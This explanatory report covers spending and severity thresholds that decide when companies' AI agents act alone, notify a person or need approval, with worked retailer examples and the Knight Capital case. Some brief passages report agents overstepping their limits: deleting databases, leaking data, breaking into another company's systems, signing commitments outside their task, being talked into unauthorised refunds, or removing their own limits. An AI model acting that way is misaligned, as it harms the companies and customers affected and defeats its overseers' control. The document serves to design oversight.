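# Cost and severity thresholds for human notice or approval of automated company actions

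## What companies let software decide, and where people come in

Companies use AI agents to pay refunds, buy advertising, enter orders and repair failing computer services. These agents are programs that run on large language models and carry out tasks through other software. Many companies let an agent act alone up to a threshold and bring in a person beyond it. A threshold is a stated amount of money or level of severity at which the rule for handling an action changes. Past it, the agent may have to tell someone, wait for someone's consent, or refuse the action.

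An autonomous action is a step, such as making a payment or changing a running system, that has effects outside the software and that the software takes without a person deciding on it. A person may have written the policy that permits the action or may read about it the next morning, but it is still autonomous if nobody chose that particular refund or restart. Even a simple twenty-year-old script that restarts a crashed server at night takes autonomous actions.

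### What companies had handed over by late 2026

Two versions of a call-centre system from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, fall on either side of that definition. In November 2025, AWS added AI agents that pulled up a customer's order history, calculated the refund and started the return, but its *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) presents them as help for a human representative who is handling the conversation. The version announced on November 30, 2026 handles ordinary cases without the representative. As Wheatley reported in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026), the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It refers the case to a person only if the amount exceeds the company's refund limit or the case needs human judgment. This is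 a vendor's launch-day description, so it is better evidence of what companies can now buy than of what they are using. The same release includes tools for finding agents that hand too many cases to people, and companies that judge their agents this way will be under some pressure to raise their limits.

Advertising buyers have described the mechanics in more detail. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) breaks every such limit into a measure (what the company counts), a limit (how much) and an escalation path (who receives the request, and what happens if nobody answers). The documentation for the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard that lets buying and selling agents deal with each other, gives the example of a campaign with a $50,000 budget. On its own, the buying agent may move up to $5,000 between sellers and spend up to $20,000 on one transaction. When it proposes a $25,000 purchase of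 television advertising, a second program, the governance agent, flags the excess, and a human approves the purchase on the condition that delivery reports arrive weekly.

The dollar figures there are illustrations, and actual advertising firms differ a good deal in how much they delegate. Agents on Yahoo's ad-buying platform make changes only when a user approves them, according to Rijo. Fluency, which says it manages $3 billion a year in advertising spend, does not let language models execute anything. Conventional programs handle the spending under each advertiser's rules, and a campaign starts only after the advertiser's team approves it. Rijo describes this as a threshold of zero for the model. The conventional programs still act autonomously in the sense above, because nobody decides on each bid.

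Some companies limit what software may do by the kind of action rather than by amount. The used-car chain CarMax sends every incoming customer call to AI voice agents and wants them to book appraisals, visits and test drives. People still handle the sale, according to the title of PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026).

Monetary limits are harder to apply to system changes, such as a new setting on a live database, and to incident response, the work of finding and repairing an outage. Unlike a refund, a restart has no stated amount of money attached. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, mentions dozens of cases in which agents trying to finish a task leaked customer data, took critical databases offline or deleted them. A spending limit would have caught few of these, since deleting a database costs nothing at the time.

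How much of business now runs this way is hard to measure. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an investor-relations technology company, cites OpenAI's figure that agents accounted for 64% of the text its business products generated in June 2026. Agents produce far more text per task than chats do, so the share of decisions that companies have handed over is probably much smaller. The piece also cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years and one in five had a mature system for governing them.

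### Where the limits come from

Companies had spending limits for people long before they had them for software. They usually set these limits in a delegation-of-authority table, which lists the largest commitment each role may make without someone else's consent. A manager can approve up to one amount, a director up to a higher one, and the board takes anything above that. The accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed more than 200 of the society's members, and EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency* reports that nearly 90% had a delegation-of-authority policy. Most start with the board's powers and pass them down layer by layer. For the format, 54% preferred a memo explaining the delegation together with a grid of the amounts.

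A procurement policy posted under the name of Bukhatir Group, a conglomerate in the United Arab Emirates, has a typical approval grid for purchase orders, contracts, amendments and write-offs. The amounts are in dirhams, at about 3.67 to the US dollar, so the lowest band ends near $13,600 and the board's begins near $5.4 million.

| Value of the commitment (dirhams) | Who approves | Who else has a part |
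|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | Department head | Nobody |
| 50,001 to 250,000 | Head of the business unit | Nobody |
| 250,001 to 1,000,000 | Head of supply chain and head of the business unit | Chief financial officer receives notice |
| 1,000,001 to 5,000,000 | Chief financial officer and head of the business unit | Chief executive receives notice |
| 5,000,001 to 20,000,000 | Chief executive | Chief financial officer must also approve |
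| Above 20,000,000 | Board of directors | Chief executive and chief financial officer must also approve |

Under the third and fourth rows, a commitment of 600,000 dirhams needs two signatures, and the chief financial officer hears about it but doesn't have to approve it. So the old practice already separated approval from notice, and used notice for amounts that a senior person should know about but doesn't need to hold up.

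Governments wrote similar ceilings into law. In the United States, a 1994 act let federal officials buy goods worth up to $2,500 without competing quotes and allowed a simplified procedure for purchases up to $100,000. According to Rijo, a federal rule published in August 2025 raised these limits to $15,000 and $350,000.

Alongside the table, companies rely on segregation of duties, which requires one person to request a payment and another to approve it. Often a third releases the money. Where companies follow this rule, an employee who wants to steal needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past two people before it costs anything. The table limits how large a commitment can get before it needs approval from someone more senior, while segregation of duties applies to payments of any size.

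### Why agents strain both controls

In one respect, a delegation table works better for software than for people. Respondents to the EY survey complained that employees had too little training in the policy (the top complaint, at 36%) and that the policy was hard to track and enforce. An agent's limit can be written into code that checks every request, so nobody has to remember it.

Gutierrez (2026), in *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, a brief from the consultancy Bain, warns that agents make spending decisions in real time and that financial controls are struggling to keep up. Part of the reason is that a limit on each transaction used to roughly limit the total as well, because a person can handle only so many transactions in a day. If a clerk may refund up to $200 per case and handles 50 cases a day, the most the clerk can wrongly pay out in a day is $10,000. An agent with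 the same limit that closes a case every 90 seconds, around the clock, handles 960 cases a day and could wrongly pay out $192,000, about 19 times as much.

According to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026), the consumer-goods company Unilever receives about 2 million orders a year as emails, spreadsheets and photographs of paper forms, and its five AI agents read, check and enter an order in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes. If a person spent one minute checking each order, the checking would take about 33,000 hours a year, or roughly 18 full-time jobs. A company with that many orders has to choose which ones a person sees, and a threshold is the simplest way to choose.

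Agents can also undermine segregation of duties, because one agent may hold several jobs at once. To be useful in a finance department, an agent needs access to email, the purchasing system, the accounts and the bank. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that authority is a bigger risk here than invented facts, because an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines duties that decades of financial controls have kept separate. For example, a forged email might ask for payment to a new supplier. The agent could add the supplier, match the invoice, approve it and pay, because it has permission for each step, and no one else would check the payment. If the invoice were below the spending limit, the delegation table wouldn't stop the payment either.

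One remedy is to split the work between agents, as the Ad Context Protocol does. The buying agent must submit its full request to a separate governance agent before it buys, and sellers run their own check, so the buyer cannot skip the step. This probably gives more protection when the checkers differ from each other, because two copies of one model have a good chance of both being fooled by the same forged email, while two people may react to it differently.

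### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about automation distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human in the loop decides whether an action goes ahead. For example, an agent prepares a refund but doesn't send the money until a person agrees. A human on the loop watches actions as they happen and can stop or reverse them.

When the person is asleep, an agent with a human in the loop waits until morning, while an agent with a human on the loop carries on. Which is worse depends on the action. A $25,000 advertising purchase can usually wait a night, but waiting during an outage loses sales, because customers can't buy anything until a person or software repairs the fault.

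According to Wheatley, most businesses keep a human in the loop for critical decisions, and many users complain that this defeats the purpose of automation because the agents are constantly waiting for people. In response, AWS is selling a service, still in preview in December 2026, that uses mathematical proof to check that an agent cannot break rules written by the company using it. A cheaper response is to put people "on the loop", where they monitor agents instead of approving each action, but this works only if they notice problems in time to act. Bolling reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 instances of an AI system from OpenAI's internal security testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team took three days to realize that its own agents were responsible. An ordinary retailer's agents are unlikely to do anything similar,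 but the retailer is also unlikely to have as good a security team.

A person's role often changes at a threshold. In Amazon's refund product, the company's staff are in the loop for refunds above the limit and at most on the loop for refunds below it.

### A retailer with two agents

The running example is an invented online retailer with two agents. One talks to customers and issues refunds. The other watches the website for outages, looks for the cause when something fails, and changes settings or restarts services to fix it. The outage agent has only one rule about involving people: "notify the duty manager when an incident's cost passes $5,000". The duty manager is whichever employee is on call that night.

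The rule is harder to apply during an incident. Suppose the checkout page starts rejecting some customers' cards at two on a Saturday morning. The agent moves payments to a backup provider, which charges higher fees, and rents extra servers to handle customers who keep retrying. Before dawn, the cost passes $5,000 by some ways of counting but not others.

Under a literal reading of the rule, the agent messages the duty manager and keeps working. The manager, who knew nothing before the message, is now on the loop and can step in, but the agent doesn't need approval to continue. The rule's author may have intended this, or may have assumed the agent would stop and wait for an answer. The rule also doesn't cover what the agent should do if the manager sleeps through the message.

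What counts toward the $5,000 is just as unclear. The agent's own spending on fees and servers is easy to add up, but it may be the smallest part. The lost sales are probably larger, but the retailer can only estimate them, because some of the customers who gave up at two will come back at nine. The outage also led other customers to pay twice. The refund agent will start paying them back in the morning, one small refund at a time, and the outage agent may never have a record of those refunds. If the fault goes away at three and returns at four, the retailer also has to decide whether to count one incident or two.

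A $5,000 loss threshold doesn't suit every shop. A shop that takes $100,000 an hour loses that much in three minutes of complete outage, so its duty manager would get a message about almost every fault, including many that ended before the manager could respond. At a shop that takes $5,000 on a good day, the checkout could be down all day without anyone being notified.

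## Stopping, asking, notifying and reporting later

Under the retailer's rule, the outage agent notifies someone when an incident's cost passes $5,000. A notification goes to a person at once, while the action goes ahead. The retailer could attach any of three other responses to the same amount. Under a hard cap, the system refuses the action. At an approval gate, the action waits until a person or another reviewer allows it. An after-the-fact summary periodically lists actions the agent has already completed.

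| Response | What happens at the threshold | Who has to act | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | The system refuses the action | Nobody, unless someone wants to raise the cap | The system keeps refusing |
| Approval gate | The action waits | A reviewer, before the action | Depends on how the company set the gate |
| Notification | The action goes ahead and a person gets a message | Nobody, though the person may step in | The agent carries on |
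| After-the-fact summary | The action goes ahead and appears in the next report | Nobody until the report arrives | The action stands, and the agent may repeat it |

### The $5,000 rule under each response

Suppose the retailer counts only what the outage agent spends. The card fault begins at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and the backup provider's fees and the extra servers together cost $2,500 an hour, so spending reaches $5,000 at 4 a.m., three hours before the duty manager wakes up.

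With a hard cap, the retailer's payment and cloud accounts refuse new charges from four o'clock. The agent can no longer use the backup provider, so the checkout goes back to rejecting some customers' cards and the retailer loses sales. Spending may still exceed $5,000, because servers the agent has already rented keep costing money until something shuts them down.

An approval gate that waits for an answer has the same effect as the cap until the manager replies. The shop loses ten minutes of backup payments if the message wakes the manager and the answer comes in ten minutes, and three hours of them if not.

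With a notification, the agent sends its message at four and carries on. By seven it has spent $12,500, and the checkout has worked all night. The retailer would probably be happy with that if the agent was right about the fault. If the agent was wrong and the backup provider wasn't needed, the retailer has wasted $7,500 since the message went out.

If the retailer relies on a summary that arrives at nine on Monday and the agent never finds the underlying fault, the spending continues for 55 hours and totals $137,500. A summary is much less risky for actions that somebody can still reverse on Monday.

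A $6,000 refund can usually wait until morning, so the retailer might hold refunds for human approval but handle outages differently, even when the amount is the same.

Some responses fall between refusing an action and allowing it. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its budget, so that it can keep finishing tasks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. For example, at four in the morning the retailer's system could narrow the agent's authority, letting the agent keep paying the backup provider but not rent more servers.

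### The three tiers in AWS's guidance

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS advises companies that run agents on its cloud to sort every action into one of three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk and go ahead with an operator's knowledge. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit consent.

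The tiers depend on impact and reversibility, so they cover actions that a spending limit would miss, such as deleting a database, which clearly belongs in the approve tier. The wording is less helpful for small payments. A company can rarely get a $40 refund back from a customer, so on a literal reading every refund is irreversible and needs approval, which would be impractical for a call centre. A company still has to decide how large an irreversible action must be before a person reviews it.

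AWS also advises showing the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and the history of what the agent has done so far. In the retailer's case, the reviewer would see the agent's proposal to keep sending payments through the backup provider at about $2,500 an hour, its reasons for blaming the main provider, the likely effect of a refusal on the checkout, and the fixes that have already failed. If the agent writes all of this itself, the reviewer is mostly checking whether the agent's account is consistent. A figure from another system, such as a live count of rejected cards, would help the reviewer notice a wrong diagnosis.

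Before a request reaches a person, an automated filter should reject anything that clearly breaks the company's policies, so that reviewers get only the ambiguous cases. AWS also advises companies to log who decided, when and why, and to watch the length of the queue, which grows when the gate sends reviewers more requests than they can read.

Reviewers are sometimes unavailable, and AWS warns that a workflow without a timeout can leave an agent stalled indefinitely. It suggests sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or using a safe default. The retailer might try the duty manager at four and the head of engineering at ten past. But the head of engineering may be asleep too, so the company has to choose what happens when nobody answers, however many reviewers it adds.

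### When nobody answers

A company can set an approval gate to "wait until approved", which blocks the action if the reviewer doesn't respond, or to "proceed unless vetoed", which lets the action go ahead after a delay. The two work the same way for a reviewer who answers promptly. If the reviewer sleeps through the delay, "proceed unless vetoed" serves only as a notification, and the action goes ahead without review.

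Suppose that over a year of nights the outage agent asks permission for 100 actions that turn out to be wrong. The duty manager answers 60 of the requests in time and correctly refuses 70% of those, or 42. The other 58 wrong actions go ahead under "proceed unless vetoed", but only 18 do under "wait until approved", because the 40 actions whose requests went unanswered never run. However, the stricter setting also holds up 40% of the agent's correct actions, and a reasonably good agent proposes far more correct actions than wrong ones.

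Software vendors also choose what happens by default when no one responds, and the default isn't always the cautious option. HiveMQ sells software that connects factory machines, and its agents can run each action in an autonomous, supervised or controlled "lane". According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a supervised agent asks for review and, if no one responds in time, continues, skips the action for now or cancels it, depending on a preset choice. If the customer hasn't set anything, the agent waits five minutes and then acts as if a person had approved.

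HiveMQ describes the controlled lane as one in which the agent acts only after explicit approval. But the default in every lane is to continue when a request times out, and HiveMQ tells administrators to set controlled actions to "reject". If an administrator chooses the controlled lane but leaves the timeout setting unchanged, the agent might act without approval. Administrators would be wise to test this by sending a harmless request and leaving it unanswered.

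Rejecting unanswered requests can also be unsafe. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent finds that products are failing quality checks and asks permission to stop the production line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps turning out products that may be defective. Similarly, according to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, a customer can have a restriction on its account take effect automatically when costs pass a threshold, or only after manual approval. With manual approval, if nobody approves the restriction, spending can continue.

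Asking which result the company could more easily recover from in the morning is more useful than asking whether to approve or reject the action. For a large refund, that result is nearly always the unpaid refund. For the outage agent, it is probably a working checkout and a larger bill, at least up to some amount, beyond which the retailer would want a hard cap.

For hours when nobody is on duty, HiveMQ suggests sending the request to someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, or letting the action proceed after a short timeout. It limits the last option to actions that can tolerate running without approval. For those actions, a company could instead remove the approval step and send a notification, which would at least avoid implying that somebody had agreed.

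### Spend alerts and spend limits

Companies that build agents on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models pay for each request their software sends through an application programming interface (API). Both vendors let customers set a monthly spending amount at which they either get an email or have their requests stopped, depending on which control they have switched on.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes between spend alerts and hard limits. When spending reaches an alert's threshold, OpenAI sends a notification and continues to process requests. Once spending reaches a hard limit, further requests fail with an error. Entering a "Monthly spend limit" doesn't create a hard limit unless the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI recommends setting alerts far enough below the hard limit to give someone time to investigate or raise it. It also warns that a hard limit can interrupt a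 live service, and that spending can slightly exceed the limit before enforcement takes effect.

Customers have mistaken spending alerts for spending caps before. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes older OpenAI help text in which the "monthly budget" was a soft threshold, and requests continued after spending passed it. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer who had thought a project's limit was a cap said OpenAI's support staff had explained that it only sent notifications. These individual complaints don't show how common the mistake was, but it is easy to make when a company labels an alert as a limit.

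Anthropic separates the controls in much the same way. *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* describes the monthly limit for a workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) and the email notification as two different settings. According to *Rate limits*, once spending reaches a limit the customer has set, requests fail until the limit resets or someone raises or removes it. Anthropic also sets its own monthly caps for most customers, from $500 on the lowest standard tier to $200,000 on the highest.

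Even an enforced limit may not cover everything a customer expects. According to Anthropic, a limit on the default workspace might not count or stop some usage, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts for customers. The limit on the whole organization does cover those sessions, but a company that set only the workspace limit might have no working limit on them.

A hard cap works better when people can raise it quickly. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* describes such a process for companies whose employees use its models. An employee who needs more than the cap allows sends a request, and an administrator approves a new amount or refuses. The old cap applies until the administrator answers, so this works as an approval gate in which an unanswered request counts as a refusal. Anthropic also suggests raising an engineer's cap during an incident, once software has confirmed that the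 incident is real and that the engineer is assigned to it, and lowering the cap afterwards. The retailer could do the same for its outage agent.

All these limits apply only to what a company pays to use the models. An agent could stay well within its API budget and still refund $100,000 of the retailer's money, so the retailer needs a separate limit on refunds.

### Where to enforce a limit

The easiest way to set a refund limit is to write "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions. A language model reads that rule along with the rest of the conversation, including the customer's messages. It will usually comply, but AWS warns that agents may misinterpret business rules or act outside their intended authority, and a customer may persuade the agent that a manager has already agreed to an exception.

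The alternative is to put the check in ordinary software between the agent and the payment system. AWS released a product of this kind in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request an agent makes to another system and checks it against the company's written policies. By default, the gateway blocks any action that no policy permits. If a customer talks the agent into a $3,000 refund that no policy permits, the gateway still blocks the request.

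AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example policy that lets one named user process refunds, but only for "$500 or less". The code beneath it permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Companies should test a limit at the exact amount as well as on either side of it, since round figures are common in refunds and invoices.

A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent that also holds a password for the payment provider can go around it. The refund policy also applies to each request separately, so it would allow any number of $499 refunds. Tallam counts this among the main weaknesses of existing policy software, which evaluates each request independently and keeps no record of the agent's earlier actions. Speed isn't much of an obstacle to a better check. In Tallam's test implementation, the core of the policy engine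 took less than ten microseconds per decision, though that figure excludes the rest of a working system.

The safest place for a limit is the system that carries out the action, because every route to the action has to pass through it. This is the payment system for refunds and, for website changes, the deployment system, which installs new code and settings on live servers. The agent also mustn't have permission to edit the limit. An outage agent with full administrator rights could remove its own limit while trying to fix the checkout.

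### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty trading software. Knight had warning messages, a position limit and people watching a screen, but none of them stopped the trading. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

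Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the marker that had once switched it on. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and didn't retest the function.

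When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight employees between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and in effect had nobody responsible for answering them. Staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the loss.

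The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control, so the router kept trading after the account passed it. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. No person could have approved or vetoed trades that quickly, so only a hard cap could have held the position near $2 million.

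Senior employees saw the positions growing, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

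According to the SEC, one of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm hadn't built a similar stop for the router. Given what happened, almost any cap would have been better than none, but if the account often passed $2 million on busy mornings, stopping at that figure would have delayed customers' orders needlessly, and Knight would have needed a higher one.

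American brokers were already legally required to have such a stop. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The rule leaves the broker to choose appropriate dollar amounts.

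The rule requires human oversight as well as these caps. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after trades, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply. The financial controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't control its own limit. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), for a failure that had already nearly bankrupted the firm.

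## What a limit counts: spending, losses, severity and running totals

The "cost" in the retailer's $5,000 rule could mean the amount spent, the loss so far, the loss expected by the end of the incident, or the most the company could lose. During a single outage, the largest of these can be several hundred times the smallest.

Suppose the retailer's checkout fails completely at six on a Tuesday evening. The retailer loses $200 a minute, of which $190 is profit on missed sales and $10 pays for extra servers that the outage agent rents while it looks for the fault. Similar faults take about an hour to fix. If the agent can't fix this one and nobody else notices, the checkout stays down until staff arrive at nine the next morning.

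| What the retailer counts | Total after 25 minutes | When it reaches $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the agent has spent | $250 | After 8 hours and 20 minutes |
| Loss so far | $5,000 | After 25 minutes |
| Expected loss for the whole outage | $12,000 | At the first forecast |
| Most the retailer could lose by 9 a.m. | $180,000 | Before the outage starts |

A limit on the amount spent is the easiest to enforce, because a payment system can check the size of a payment before making it. The amount spent is also the least informative measure during an outage. The retailer's maximum possible loss is useless as an alarm, since every complete outage would set it off, but it helps the retailer decide beforehand what the agent may do on its own.

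Most people would probably take the rule to mean the loss so far, which is an estimate. A dashboard showing lost sales would reach $5,000 in about eight minutes. But if the retailer keeps 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and half of the missed customers come back later to buy, the true loss would take about 48 minutes to reach $5,000.

Banks have had to settle questions like these because their past losses affect how much capital they must hold. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sets out how larger banks should record losses from fraud, mistakes and system failures, normally those of €20,000 or more. A bank counts repairs and legal fees but not later upgrades, and it may subtract a recovery only once it has received the money. Under these rules, the retailer would count a contractor's fee for fixing the checkout,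 but not the cost of better monitoring bought the following week. It also wouldn't subtract the compensation promised by the payment provider until the money arrived.

The Committee's list of items to count doesn't include lost sales, which make up most of the retailer's loss. When calculating losses for an alarm, the retailer should include lost sales and ignore possible recoveries, because nobody knows 25 minutes into an outage how much the company will get back.

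### Late figures and forecasts

The Basel Committee also makes banks record the dates when a loss event began, when the bank discovered it and when the loss entered the accounts. For the retailer, even a delay of minutes in discovering a loss matters. Its loss reaches $5,000 at 6:25, but if its cost data run 20 minutes late, the system won't register this and message the duty manager until 6:45, when the outage has cost $9,000.

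Billing data can be much later than that. AWS typically updates the figures in its budgeting tool 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns that costs may pass a threshold before the customer is notified. An agent renting $2,500 worth of servers an hour could spend $30,000 in 12 hours. AWS also says it sends an alert on actual costs only once per budget period, so the customer won't get the same alert again if the agent overspends later in the month.

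Hard caps can lag too. Google's spending caps for its Gemini models take effect about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for any excess (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

The retailer could allow for the delay by lowering its threshold, but the right adjustment depends on how fast it is losing money. If it loses $200 a minute and its data is 20 minutes old, a $1,000 threshold means the manager gets the message when the loss has reached $5,000. At $600 a minute, the message comes at $13,000. At $20 a minute, it comes at $1,400, for a loss that may never reach $5,000.

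A forecast adjusts for the speed of the loss. At 6:25 the retailer's system has data for only the first five minutes of the outage, which cost $1,000. At $200 a minute, the 20 minutes of missing data add $4,000, for an estimated total of $5,000. The forecast uses the same data but gets a message to the manager at 6:25 instead of 6:45.

The forecast can also include losses that haven't happened yet. If a typical outage lasts an hour, the expected loss is $12,000, and the system can send a message as soon as it detects the outage. Detection might take two or three minutes with a live count of failed payments.

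The drawback of forecasting losses is false alarms. Suppose that out of 100 faults, 80 clear up by themselves after ten minutes and 20 last two hours. The average fault lasts 32 minutes and costs $6,400, so a forecast made at the start would alert the manager to all 100, including the 80 that cost only $2,000 each. If the system updates its forecast as the fault continues, it can wait until the eleventh minute, when only the long faults are left. The manager then gets 20 messages, each about a fault expected to cost $24,000, and gets them 14 minutes earlier than under a rule based on the loss so far.

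### Harm without a ready price

A data leak, like a deleted database, may cost nothing at the time. Suppose the outage agent is looking for a fault and copies a log containing 300 customers' addresses to a public web page. The retailer may later have to pay lawyers and compensate customers, but nobody could reliably estimate the amount that night.

Companies handle such cases with severity levels, which grade incidents by their effects. The retailer might put a complete checkout outage and a leak of customer data in its top level and phone the duty manager immediately for either. Some laws set their own severity criteria, which apply whatever grade the company chooses.

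A severity level can also depend on a technical measurement that is available sooner than a cost. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that checks alerts against written criteria, such as an error rate above 2% for longer than five minutes, and decides whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. For the retailer, the share of failed payments would be a good measure because it doesn't depend on assumptions about profit or returning customers.

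OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security managers, bases severity on two concepts that don't depend on prices. An agent's effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with the company's controls in force. The agent's maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

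If the retailer's refund agent has a limit of $500 per refund and no daily limit, it could pay out $500,000 in a day of 1,000 refunds without anyone else making a decision. A daily limit of $60,000 would cap the most it could pay out in a day at that amount, even though the agent could still reach the same systems and customers.

The blast radius also includes harm that involves no payment. OpenAI points out that if an agent can read sensitive customer records but needs approval to send an email, the approval doesn't undo the reading, and the information might still get out another way. The guide recommends grading an incident by what changed, what is still active and whether other agents may have the same problem. For the leaked addresses, the retailer would check whether the page is still public and whether its other agents write logs to the same place.

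### A payment within the limit but outside the task

OpenAI's guide also describes an agent that processes invoices and, to keep doing so, tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price may be below the payment limit, but renewing means signing a contract, and the company asked the agent to process invoices. An employee would probably recognize the new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover the case.

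Suppose an agent approves a renewal that costs $1,000 a month and commits the company for three years. A limit on payments would count this as $1,000, which is the wrong measure. A delegation-of-authority table would usually count it as $36,000, the value of the whole commitment. The company could correct the amount by basing the agent's limit on the whole commitment too.

A cheap contract could include terms the company would never accept, such as permission for the vendor to reuse the company's customers' documents. So a company should probably require approval for any new legal commitment, whatever its price. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for anything new, so that routine invoices still go through without human approval.

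### How much the company can undo

The harm from a wrong action also depends on how much of it the company can reverse. A $25,000 advertising order that the retailer can cancel for a 10% fee puts $2,500 at risk. A $3,000 transfer to a stranger's bank account may put the full $3,000 at risk, so a rule based only on the amount would send the less risky order to a person first. The chance to reverse an action can also expire. If the retailer can cancel the order only within 24 hours, a notification that the manager reads after that is too late.

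Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tried to score reversibility so that software can check it before each action. A person who knows the system lists how to undo each action and gives the action a score from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1. One that the company can make up for at a loss, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, scores less, and one that it can't undo scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so nine reversible steps followed by an irreversible one score 0. The software blocks anything below 0.80. If the researchers were fully confident in the scoring, an action with a loss weight of 0.1 would score 0.9 and go ahead, but a loss weight of 0.3 would reduce the score to 0.7 and the software would block the action.

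Kang and colleagues found mixed results when they tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, four models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher with the check, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, most scored lower with it, and one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure only completed tasks, so the check may have stopped some damaging actions that they don't reflect.

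Unlike AWS's three tiers, a reversibility score doesn't reflect how much damage an action could do. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the difficulty in combining reversibility with potential damage is choosing how finely to sort actions. Broad categories delay safe actions, while narrow ones need constant updates as the agent gains new tools. The retailer could start with very few categories, perhaps just "irreversible and above $500" and "any deletion of customer data".

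### Small actions that add up

A limit on single actions misses losses that build up slowly. Suppose the retailer's refund agent issues 1,000 $40 refunds a day, and 2% of them are wrong. The retailer loses $800 a day, or about $292,000 a year, though every refund is far below the $500 limit. If the $5,000 rule applied to the running total of wrong refunds, it would bring in a person after just over six days.

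The retailer doesn't know which refunds are wrong, though. It can easily keep a running total of all refunds, about $40,000 a day, but that total is a poor measure of errors. If the agent began issuing 20 more wrong refunds a day, doubling its losses, the total would rise by 2%, which is probably less than the usual difference between a Monday and a Tuesday. To estimate the loss, someone has to check a random sample. Someone checking 50 refunds a day would find about one error a day, and after a month the retailer would have a fairly good estimate.

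A running total is much better at limiting sudden, large failures. If the agent started paying $500 on every request, a $60,000 daily cap would stop it after 120 refunds. The cap would also stop correct refunds on a busy day after Christmas, so the retailer would need a quick way to raise it.

The period a limit covers matters because failures develop at different speeds. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day. The cycle limit catches a runaway loop, the task limit catches a request that grows too large, and the daily limit catches high use that continues for hours. AWS advises checking these budgets before each step instead of sending an alert afterwards.

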